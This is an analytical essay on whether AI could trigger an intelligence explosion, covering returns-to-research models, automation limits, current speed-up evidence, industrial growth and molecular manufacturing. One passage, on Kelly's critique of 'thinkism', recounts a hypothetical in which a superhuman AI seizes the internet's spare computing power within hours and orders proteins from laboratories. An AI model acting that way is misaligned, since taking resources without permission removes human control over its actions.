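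Chan and colleagues cite newer estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Only one of the three 90% ranges lies entirely above 1. They average the central figures to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and within about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

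A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17, so the timing depends less on λ than on whether r is above 1. Chan and colleagues note that the estimates of r may be too high because they come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, and some improvements credited to software may have worked only because of the extra chips. But they also note that most estimates omit improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r too low.

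### Tasks that only people can do

The calculations so far assume that machines do all the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for some work that they cannot do. Let L be the amount of human research labour, α the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and σ a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Even with unlimited machine labour, total research effort cannot exceed

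L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

When σ is near 0, every task is indispensable, and the formula reduces to a speed-up of 1/(1 − α), or 10 times L at 90% automation. When σ is 0.5, the company can partly make up for scarce human work with plentiful machine work. For instance, it can run many more tests when good judgement about which to run is scarce. The cap at 90% automation is then 100 times L.

| Share of tasks automated | Cap with σ near 0 | Cap with σ = 0.5 | Cap with σ = 0.61 |
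|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 × L | 4 × L | 6 × L |
| 90% | 10 × L | 100 × L | 370 × L |
| 99% | 100 × L | 10,000 × L | 130,000 × L |

Tadepalli uses 0.61 as his main value but allows anything from 0 to 0.83. At 90% automation, the speed-up could be merely useful or could transform the field, depending on where in that range the true value falls.

In this model, an explosion requires AI to become more efficient and take on new tasks at the same time. Research runs into the cap if AI can't take on new tasks. Without efficiency gains, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work, and the number of machine researchers never grows. The automated share of tasks never has to reach 100%, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough.

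To estimate how fast the work left for people shrinks, Tadepalli used METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI completes half the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how human working time is spread over short and long tasks, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that remained for people. On this measure, progress is more than three times as fast as an explosion requires. The efficiency condition is met only narrowly, with an r of 1.07. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, both conditions held 49% of the time, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion.

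Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. This is surprising because most arguments about automated research concern the skills that AI still lacks. The result depends on assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But choosing a promising experiment might take an expert an hour and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. If so, the human share will shrink more slowly than the figures imply.

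AI may also help to improve some parts of the software but not others. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that this can produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, eliminating the computing power needed for one only doubles overall efficiency. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing programs run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

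### Computing power, data and time

AI companies also need chips for experiments, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. Adding millions of machine researchers would not add chips for testing their ideas, and running those researchers would leave fewer chips for experiments.

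Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This argument holds if small experiments stay informative. But more efficient software also lets researchers train larger models on the same chips, and they may then need larger experiments to learn anything about those models. If experiments have to grow in proportion, the two effects cancel. In that case, Chan and colleagues say, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion.

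Researchers don't know whether experiments have to grow in this way. They can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. But one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones, so some of the best ideas would have looked unimpressive in small tests. The possible need for larger experiments seems the most serious obstacle to a software-driven explosion, because it could remain even if machines became better than people at every research task. It would matter less if the supply of chips kept growing, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats improvements in chip design and production as feedback loops of their own.

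Data may run short as well. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Models can also learn from their own results, but this helps most where those results can be checked quickly. That is partly true of AI research, where a machine can test whether a change makes training faster, and much less true of biology.

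Training a leading model can take three months or more, and smarter researchers do not automatically shorten that time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how this delay limits growth. Suppose each generation's ability equals the previous generation's ability plus its square. Starting from 1, the next four levels are 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. At three months per generation, ability rises 1,806-fold in a year. This growth is far faster than exponential, but ability never becomes infinite. The corresponding smooth equation, which ignores the delay, reaches infinity after three months. Ord proves that infinite growth by a finite date requires the time for each round to shrink towards zero, which he thinks very unlikely. A minimum training time therefore rules out a mathematical singularity, but there could still be enormous change within a few years.

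### How much AI speeds up AI research now

By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Chan and colleagues also report a more informative figure, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. This share rose quickly, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If α is 0.26, Tadepalli's formula caps the speed-up at about 1.4 times when σ is near 0 and 2.2 times when σ is 0.61. The true limit is somewhat higher because AI also helps people with the rest of their work.

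Direct measurements of productivity are much less clear. In METR's trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. When METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because the trial missed some of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

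People's own estimates are higher. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing work worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much. The second figure is the relevant one for the feedback loop, since quick work of little value doesn't improve the next model. Anthropic's staff reported a still higher figure of 4 times. When Anthropic used a staff survey in a risk report, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its wording and people's poor record at estimating such effects.

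METR has also examined Anthropic's internal data. According to economics writer Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, METR found that AI progress at the company accelerated in late 2025, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Smith points out that the report relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability. If the guess is right, the feedback loop is already having a large effect at one company, but this doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because a better tool can speed up research once without leading to further speedups.

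Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the difference using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. On past trends, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the index. They assume that each doubling of efficiency requires twice the research effort (an r of 1). For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must make AI research twice as productive, a gain of about 15% per point. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If research became 4 times as productive over that period, as the company's staff reported, the gain was about 9% per point, well short of the 15% required.

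This average could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each point would have added about 19%, and the loop would already be strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is rising, but also that the fourfold figure is too high. Using METR's survey figures of 1.4 to 2 times instead, each point adds only 2% to 4%.

### What AI researchers expect

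For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited to discuss these questions, in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. The most common constraint was limited computing power, mentioned in 11 interviews, and data came up in five.

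Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail. Sceptics replied that companies have to impress investors, and company researchers admitted that believers are more likely to join. A student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The interviewers found many of the participants through papers on self-improvement or through other participants, so the 20 out of 25 can't be taken to represent the whole field.

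Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Later evidence only partly supports this expectation. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Yet Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

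### Thorstad's objections and the replies

David Thorstad, the philosopher who rejected Chalmers's defence of the proportionality thesis, thinks we should consider an intelligence explosion unlikely unless much stronger evidence appears. According to Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper, his first argument is that researchers find the easy ideas early. From 1971 to 2014, for example, chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research productivity fell 18-fold.

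This example is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. Research productivity fell 18-fold, so the industry needed 18 times the research effort to keep the same pace, which is a little over four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors doubled more than 21 times. That gives an r of about 5, far above the level at which a feedback loop accelerates. The figure doesn't carry over directly to AI, because the effort included much expensive equipment that machine researchers could not replace by thinking. Still, diminishing returns to research can be compatible with an explosion, depending on how steep they are.

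Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, because AI depends on many components and the slowest to improve will limit the rest. One commenter on Harris's summary replied that the components can partly replace one another. A company that lacks data can develop software that learns from less of it, or use spare computing power to produce more. Another commenter thought the same objection would have ruled out machines surpassing people at chess and Go, which they have done. But chess and Go programs could easily practise against themselves, which avoids the bottleneck in dispute. The first reply is better, though it amounts to a claim that σ is well above 0, and the evidence on that is poor.

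He also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold in 50 years, but nobody would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In problems such as chess and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. But this argument, like Chalmers's, depends on the scale of measurement. In chess, a fixed gain in rating multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor, so the same progress can look linear in ratings and exponential in odds. The models of recursive self-improvement avoid this problem when they count machine researchers, but it returns when modelers try to estimate how many average researchers one brilliant machine is worth.

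Thorstad's remaining objection, and the hardest to answer, is that anyone who predicts an explosion has to show that the returns to research stay high throughout, which examples from one period cannot do. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, because computing has physical limits, and they don't know how much progress is possible before then. The estimates of r made since Thorstad wrote are the kind of evidence he asked for. They make an explosion plausible, but most are too uncertain to show that it is likely.

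### Naam, Garicano and Imas on rising costs

In a guest post on Smith's blog in September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued that an explosion was not imminent and estimated that the feedback loop was 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion's summary, OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short parts of the research process, each gain in capability adds less speed than the last, and faster progress will need exponentially more chips and money. Naam also doubts that large teams of AI agents are as effective as many people think.

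The size of the gap depends mainly on which estimate of AI's usefulness one accepts. The 4 times reported by Anthropic's staff makes the loop a little under two times too weak by the method of Cunningham and colleagues. METR's survey figures make it roughly 3.5 to 7 times too weak, which overlaps with Naam's range. Naam's estimate is reasonable for the present, since METR had good reasons to distrust Anthropic's survey. It is less useful as a forecast because AI's share of the work at Anthropic has been rising fast, and a loop that is several times too weak now may not be in a year.

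Naam's claim that there was no sign of faster AI progress is more doubtful. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method can speed up progress without any feedback loop, so the finding contradicts Naam about the trend but not necessarily about its cause.

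The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but show that each unit of it has required more research spending than the last. They conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Rising costs alone would not rule one out, since progress accelerates in Eth and Davidson's example even though research gets harder. Spending has also gone into chips for larger models, so its growth doesn't measure how much harder the software problems have become.

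The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who gives the most confident reply to the sceptics, thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI was unreliable at addition in 2023 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. In both fields, he says, a machine can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and much of the progress comes from persistence and from combining ideas. He adds that machines work about ten times as fast as people and never stop, so each could do about 50 times as much work in a week. The comparison suits the parts of AI research that take little computing power. But AI research also needs experiments, which a proof does not, and a machine may still have to wait weeks for a training run however fast it works.

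### Superhuman AI without an explosion

Smith doubts that this debate matters as much as people in AI safety think. He argues that if an explosion is possible, slowing AI down by half would only delay the explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030, and safety research could not keep up once it began. His argument assumes that AI becomes almost godlike as soon as it reaches a threshold, but the equations for recursive self-improvement contain no such threshold. If r were only slightly above 1, acceleration would take years to build up, and people could still slow it down after it started.

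His other argument is stronger. In about three years, AI has gone from failing at simple addition to solving problems no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. If capabilities keep rising at their present steady rate, he expects AI to be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, and he thinks robotics will follow. AI could then become vastly more capable than people even if the feedback loop never sustains itself.

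Eth and Davidson's figures support this. If r is only 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so progress slows. The software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. They think the best AI systems now gain roughly that much in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. The 30-fold improvement would come when machines could already do all the work of AI researchers.

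But Smith's steady rate has required rapidly growing inputs. In the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown more than threefold a year. If Garicano and Imas are right that each step costs more than the last, progress will slow when investors can no longer pay for the next one, unless AI's own research makes up the difference. It could do so even if the feedback loop were too weak to cause an explosion.

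## How machine intelligence might lead to other technologies

Machines that were superhuman at research would still have to produce something other than better machines. Good's phrase about the last invention takes this for granted, but getting from clever machines to new medicines, materials or robots depends on four premises:

1. Many physically possible technologies remain undiscovered.
2. A shortage of research effort is the main thing delaying their discovery.
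3. Machines could supply far more research effort than people do.
4. People or machines could turn the designs into working devices with the tools available.

If one of these is false for a particular technology, superhuman AI could exist for decades without producing it. The second and fourth vary a lot between technologies, since some need slow experiments or factories that don't exist yet. The first and third are easier to generalize about.

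The best evidence for the first premise is that living things contain machines nobody knows how to build. Ribosomes assemble proteins from coded instructions, and a population of fruit flies can double its total brainpower in days, as Forethought points out. Present technology is also far from known physical limits. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about a million-fold before reaching the minimum energy that ordinary computing requires. This leaves plenty to discover, but it doesn't show that any particular device is possible, because engineers may never get close to the physical limits, and living cells show only that machines like cells can work.

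### More, faster and better researchers

Machines could add to research effort by increasing the number of researchers, working faster, or judging better which ideas to test. Suppose 100 chemists are looking for a molecule with some useful property. Together they assess 1,000 candidates a year, and about one in 10,000 works, so they can expect the search to take ten years. The expected time would fall to one year with ten times as many chemists, with chemists who worked ten times as fast, or with chemists who could discard nine-tenths of the bad candidates at a glance.

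Suppose a chemistry project has ten steps, each of which depends on the one before and takes a chemist a year. A thousand chemists still need ten years. Chemists who work ten times as fast need one year, provided they never have to wait for anything. Better chemists might find a route with only three steps. More people don't always make up for less skill. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, won a game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move.

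MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, combine all three effects into "AI research effort", measured as the number of human researchers who would contribute as much by working remotely. To estimate its growth, they multiply two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the supply of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. If all of this goes into running more copies, the number of machine researchers grows 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year. They call the first rate 600 times faster, based on the percentages (2,400% and 4%). The gap in doubling times is smaller but still large, at about two and a half months for machines and 18 years for people.

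They imagine starting with the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers. Growing 25-fold a year, these would match the world's ten million or so human researchers after about 17 months and outnumber the world's population after three and a half years.

The argument is weakest in its starting condition. The tenfold fall is in the price of a fixed level of performance, and even a million cheap copies of a model that can't do research can't do the work of one researcher. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore apply their forecast to the period after machines match the research labour of all humans, which they think likely within two decades. The third premise seems most likely to hold in programming and mathematics, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and proves long-standing conjectures.

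Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that in some ways, determining these structures by experiment would have taken millions of researcher-years. AlphaFold did replace a great deal of human effort, but biology did not advance by millions of researcher-years, because nobody would have spent that long on those particular proteins.

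### A century of progress in a decade

To turn research effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same kind of equation that other researchers use for AI software, with values for the economy as a whole:

growth rate of technology = c × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and c is a constant. With these values, 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Ideas also get much harder to find as technology improves. If research effort grows at 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year.

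To get a century of such progress in a decade, technology has to improve ten times as fast. Because of the duplicated work, this takes about 22 times as much research effort at the start. The effort must then grow by 40% a year to keep up with the harder problems, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. The total increase is a little over 600-fold.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year after machines draw level with people, or about ten million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress in that decade, so technology would advance only about 30 times as fast as usual. They estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require about 1,000 times the research effort, which they raise to 10,000 times because they expect experiments and equipment to slow things down. Even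 the conservative scenario easily exceeds this, so they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

To illustrate, they compress the years after 1925 by the same factor. The first Moon landing then comes in mid-1929, the atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Because their subject is how to prepare, they focus mostly on dangerous technologies they expect from the next such period, including engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, nuclear arsenals many times larger than today's, reliable lie detection, and ways of altering people's preferences. They also expect medicines that greatly extend healthy life and factories that build products with atomic precision.

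MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, however, concerns average progress across fields. They say it could come true even if medicine and particle physics did not advance at all, as long as fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced enough to compensate. This makes the forecast easier to defend but much less useful for predicting a particular technology, because a century of average progress could happen in a decade without producing most of the items on their list.

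### Three explosions and three feedback loops

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect three explosions, each helping to start the next. In the intelligence explosion, AI improves AI. In the technology explosion, the resulting machines do research in every other field, including robotics. In the industrial explosion, robots build factories that make more robots, so growth in production no longer depends on people being born and trained. Robotics is the main link between these explosions. General-purpose robots need good control, which is largely a software problem, and low prices, which come with better designs and mass production. More factories would supply AI with more chips and electricity.

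Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops through which advances in this sequence could improve AI, and gives very rough figures for each.

| Feedback loop | What AI has to take over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | All AI research | About 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | Trillion-fold |
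| Chip technology | All research and design at chip companies and their suppliers | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | Million-fold |
| Chip production | All the labour of building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

The software loop can run on chips that already exist. The chip-technology loop requires AI that can do the research of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. This work is more varied than AI research, and specialists pass on much of their knowledge in person, which leaves little for a machine to learn from. AI would probably have to improve first, and the software loop is one way it could. Existing factories, with their human workers, would still have to make the new chips. The chip-production loop requires AI good enough to control robots that do everything from mining the raw materials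 to running the finished factory.

The later loops could start without an explosion in the earlier ones, because ordinary progress could also produce AI good enough for chip research. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three. These odds apply only after AI has taken over all the work in those loops, and they leave out regulation and war. The 90% therefore assumes robots that can build and run a chip factory without people, which may be the hardest step.

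Forethought finds three scenarios plausible. In one, a large software explosion takes only months and quickly leads to the other two loops. In another, the software explosion stops after roughly a thousand-fold improvement, and chips and factories slowly take over as the main source of progress. In the third, software and chip design are not enough to make progress accelerate, and AI becomes far superhuman only after a long industrial expansion. The factories then come before most of the intelligence, which is the reverse of the order MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

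### How fast robots and factories could multiply

In *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the industrial explosion into three phases. At first, AI directs human workers. Machines then build copies of themselves without human help, and finally they manufacture things with atomic precision. Davidson and MacAskill think the case for a self-sustaining loop is stronger in industry than in software, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots even if nobody has a new idea.

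*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how fast an economy could grow if robots supplied all the labour. Binder used data on each industry's equipment and the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. If the economy reinvests all its output, that output doubles about once a year using the production methods of 2017, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consume half the output, it doubles every 20 months.

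Robots are a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of human workers, assuming everyone could move to the remaining tasks. Tadepalli's formula gives the same limit when every task is indispensable.

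Other estimates of the doubling time differ widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which a factory takes two years to build a copy of itself and three-quarters of factories do so. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson models output as proportional to the stock of machines and suggests the economy could double every month or so.

| Assumption | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
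|---|---|---|
| Factories copy themselves in two years, three-quarters reinvested | 2.5 years | 4-fold |
| US production methods, half reinvested | 20 months | 8-fold |
| US production methods, everything reinvested | 1 year | 32-fold |
| Capital grows as fast as factories can now make it | 1 month | 10¹⁸-fold |

The last figure can't hold for five years on Earth. People use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. If each unit of output kept taking as much energy as it does now, a little over 13 doublings of output would require all of that sunlight, which would take just over a year at one doubling a month.

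Binder's yearly doubling is also a maximum for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The present economy makes many consumer goods and very few robots. Binder expects the first doubling to take several years for total output and about four years for electricity generation, but thinks factories could be making tens of millions of robots a year within a few years. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production now doubles about every three years on average, and the supply of high-precision gears called reducers limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. Growing from the current 17,000 or so a year to 20 million takes about ten doublings, or 30 years at the present average pace.

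Binder's calculation assumes no new technology and no superintelligence. If it is roughly right, human-level AI could lead straight to an industrial explosion, and the other two explosions could come later or not at all. But rapid growth in factories would not by itself be a technological singularity, because the factories could all be making things people already know how to make.

### Proposals for several singularities

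Some writers treat each of these developments as a separate singularity. Louis Del Monte, who has written books on AI and nanoweapons, proposed two in HuffPost. The first, which he expects in the 2040s, comes when a machine exceeds the combined intelligence of humanity. The second, which he expects in the 2050s, is the development of self-replicating nanobots, robots too small to see that can copy themselves. He says the second depends on the first because computers already help design nearly everything, and only a machine that intelligent would have enough computing power to design the nanobots.

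This is a causal sequence, and events could prove it wrong, for instance if someone built the nanobots first. But Del Monte doesn't identify a calculation that today's computers are too weak to do. He shows only that better computers would help, which is true of almost any technology, and he gives no calculation for the gap of about ten years between the two dates.

The writer Calum Chace expects an "economic singularity" before the technological one. Chace (2025) defines the economic singularity as the moment when there are no jobs left for the vast majority of people. Chace (2015), in *Two Singularities*, predicted that AI would make most people unemployable within about three decades, and argued that this would require a new kind of economy. Hanson objected in *On Economic Singularity* that Chace relied mainly on impressive demonstrations, as people had in every earlier automation boom.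 The objection was fair when Hanson made it, but AI has since begun doing a large amount of paid work, especially in programming.

In Chace's account, however, unemployment doesn't cause the technological singularity. Both result from better AI, and unemployment comes first because AI needs less ability to replace most workers than to surpass everyone. The order may not be that simple. Binder thinks an industrial explosion could at first draw more people into factories, because the machines to replace them would not exist yet.

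Daniel Hulme, an AI entrepreneur, described seven singularities to AI Magazine (2026), one for each letter of STEEPLE, a business checklist that stands for social, technological, economic, environmental, political, legal and ethical. The social singularity is a cure for death, the ethical one is conscious machines, and the legal one is surveillance so complete that whoever controls it can easily predict and manipulate behaviour. The environmental one is a tipping point at which humanity either loses control of the planet's ecosystems or regains it. Nothing in the list makes one singularity lead to another. A cure for death could come from machine research, and so could belong in a causal sequence, but most of the others are social or moral changes relabelled as singularities.

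### Molecular manufacturing

Del Monte's nanobots come from an older idea, which is the hardest test of the claim that intelligence leads to other technologies. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "molecular assemblers", devices that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right place. Drexler later replaced free-roaming assemblers with a desktop "nanofactory" that could build another nanofactory. Inside it, tiny conveyors and arms would join molecules into small parts, and larger arms would join these into bigger ones.

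*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents an exchange of letters in which Drexler defended such assemblers. In one proposed reaction, an arm pushes a carbon-carrying molecule into a strained bond on the workpiece, twists it a quarter turn to break one of the bonds that hold the carbon to the tool, and pulls away to break the other. Drexler calculated that steps of this kind could happen about a million times a second with very few errors. If each step added one atom, an arm containing a billion atoms could assemble its own mass in about 17 minutes. He also argued that making the moving parts a million times smaller lets them work a million times as fast, which raises output per kilogram of machinery by the same factor.

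Drexler's opponent, Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, had argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, that these would be too fat to fit into the space, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. Atoms in a molecule stay attached to their neighbours, and ribosomes manage without fingers. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes work only in water and so could not make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern industry. He thought that pushing two molecules together in a dry machine would usually cause the wrong reaction.

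Drexler's argument about fingers was stronger than Smalley's. He also said that if a reaction gave the wrong product, designers could choose different molecules or positions, and that groups of atoms fixed nearby could serve some of the functions that water serves for an enzyme. Smalley made a stronger point in his closing letter, that very few reactions might work reliably. Drexler had no further letter in the exchange, and neither man could have settled the question in a letter, because it requires experiments and calculations. Smalley's claim that Drexler's lack of a working strategy amounted to admitting defeat was a bad argument.

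The physicist Richard Jones raised more specific problems in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. The surfaces of very small objects tend to rearrange themselves, and some tiny diamonds have a coating like graphite, so a diamond gear might not keep its shape. At this scale, heat makes every part wobble, including the supports. Friction in simulations was much higher than Drexler had estimated, and might overheat a machine with so much internal surface. Drexler had only outlined his electric motor. The machinery would have to take in raw materials while keeping out stray molecules such as water and oxygen. Nobody had a concrete plan for getting from present technology to a nanofactory.

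Supporters took these problems seriously. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group working towards such a factory, added them to its list of technical challenges. One commenter under Jones's post suggested that a graphite coating might be useful, and another suggested that a filter outside the machine could purify the raw materials first. The filter is a sensible idea, but it doesn't help a medical robot that has to work in blood.

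Jones considers Drexler's machines possible in theory but not a practical route, according to Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*. He does not think the laws of physics forbid them, although IEEE Spectrum gave one of his articles a subtitle saying they do, as Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology* noted. He prefers "soft" machines that work as cells do, with flexible parts that assemble themselves and use random motion. Drexler also wants to begin with soft machines, but then use them to build rigid ones. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014*, Jones said it was completely unclear how anyone would make that transition, but that he could not rule it out on technical grounds.

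AI could help with much of what Jones asked for, because five of his six challenges call largely for calculation and design, such as working out whether a part is stable or drawing a motor atom by atom. Jones said he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop the technology but would give $2 million to these preliminary studies. Few scientists wanted to do them, because few believed the technology would work. Machine researchers could do them cheaply, even if the chance of success was small. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point to synthetic biology as a possible route. Researchers in that field are learning to build parts of the cell's own machinery, and AI is already good at predicting protein structures.

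More research could also show that the nanofactory won't work. Jones complained that the field relied too much on simulations and needed experiments to check them. According to GiveWell, he attributed the slow progress mainly to the difficulty of the science, since investors had put about £1 billion into scanning tunnelling microscopy, one of the main tools for building with single atoms. In 2006 he correctly dismissed forecasts that the technology would arrive in 15 years. The case for soft machines is much stronger, because cells already work this way. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to come late in the technology explosion, which seems reasonable for the rigid kind, if it comes at all.

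### Whether other technologies could come first

Nanotechnology could also come first and lead to machine intelligence. Treder (2008), in *Vinge's Singularity*, suggested that nanofactories might make devices the size of a grain of sand, each as powerful as a supercomputer. Thousands or millions of these linked together would provide all the hardware for superintelligence, Treder wrote, but the software would still be missing. AI has since become very capable on ordinary chips, so machine intelligence no longer depends on nanofactories being built first.

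Other routes to greater intelligence would require new technology, in scanning or biology, before the intelligence explosion. Whole brain emulation, which Hanson expected to start the next growth mode, needs a way to record a brain in enough detail to copy it. Vinge's biological route needs a way to improve the brain.

With computer chips, neither computing nor nanotechnology clearly comes first. Del Monte points out that modern chips have parts small enough to count as nanotechnology, and that engineers need computers to design these chips.

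## What more intelligence cannot speed up by itself

Engineers can't test a new chip until a factory has made one, however good the design is. Waits like this cast doubt on two of the premises behind the argument that machine intelligence would bring other technologies: that a shortage of research effort is the main cause of delay, and that existing tools are enough to turn designs into working devices. The technology writer Kevin Kelly criticized both premises in *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008). "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that enough thought can solve any problem, including those that need experiments.

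### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kelly was responding to a scenario from people who expected a very sudden singularity. In it, an AI smarter than people takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and learns to design artificial proteins a few hours later. It emails orders to laboratories, and within two days a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly imagined such an AI appearing on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

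He accepted that machines would probably become smarter than people, perhaps well before 2045. But he denied that any machine could work out how cells age by reading everything ever published, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. It has to come from experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell very fast, but people can check the simulation only against real cells, which grow at their own pace.

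Kelly's argument is convincing against the two-day scenario but much weaker against a singularity that takes ten years, because he gives no estimate of how much of science is thinking and how much is waiting. He also hoped that AI would speed up discovery significantly. His conclusion that nobody needs to worry about a singularity in their lifetime doesn't follow, since a great deal can happen in a lifetime even if every experiment takes a year.

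AlphaFold has since made part of the scenario come true, and its success is evidence for both sides. It predicts protein structures without new experiments, but it was trained on structures that laboratories had determined over several decades.

### Fewer experiments, and more at once

A clever researcher can often learn the same thing from fewer experiments. Suppose exactly one of 64 proteins causes a disease, and each experiment takes a month. Testing the proteins one at a time will take about 32 months on average. If a single experiment can block half of the remaining proteins and show whether the disease disappears, six experiments are always enough, because 2⁶ is 64. The six can run at the same time if the researcher numbers the proteins from 0 to 63 in binary and each experiment blocks every protein with a 1 in a different digit position. After one month, the six results give the number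 of the protein that causes the disease.

Blocking 32 proteins at once would probably kill the cells, so real experiments rarely allow this. In the example, better planning cuts the time from 32 months to one, but going below one month would require a faster kind of experiment.

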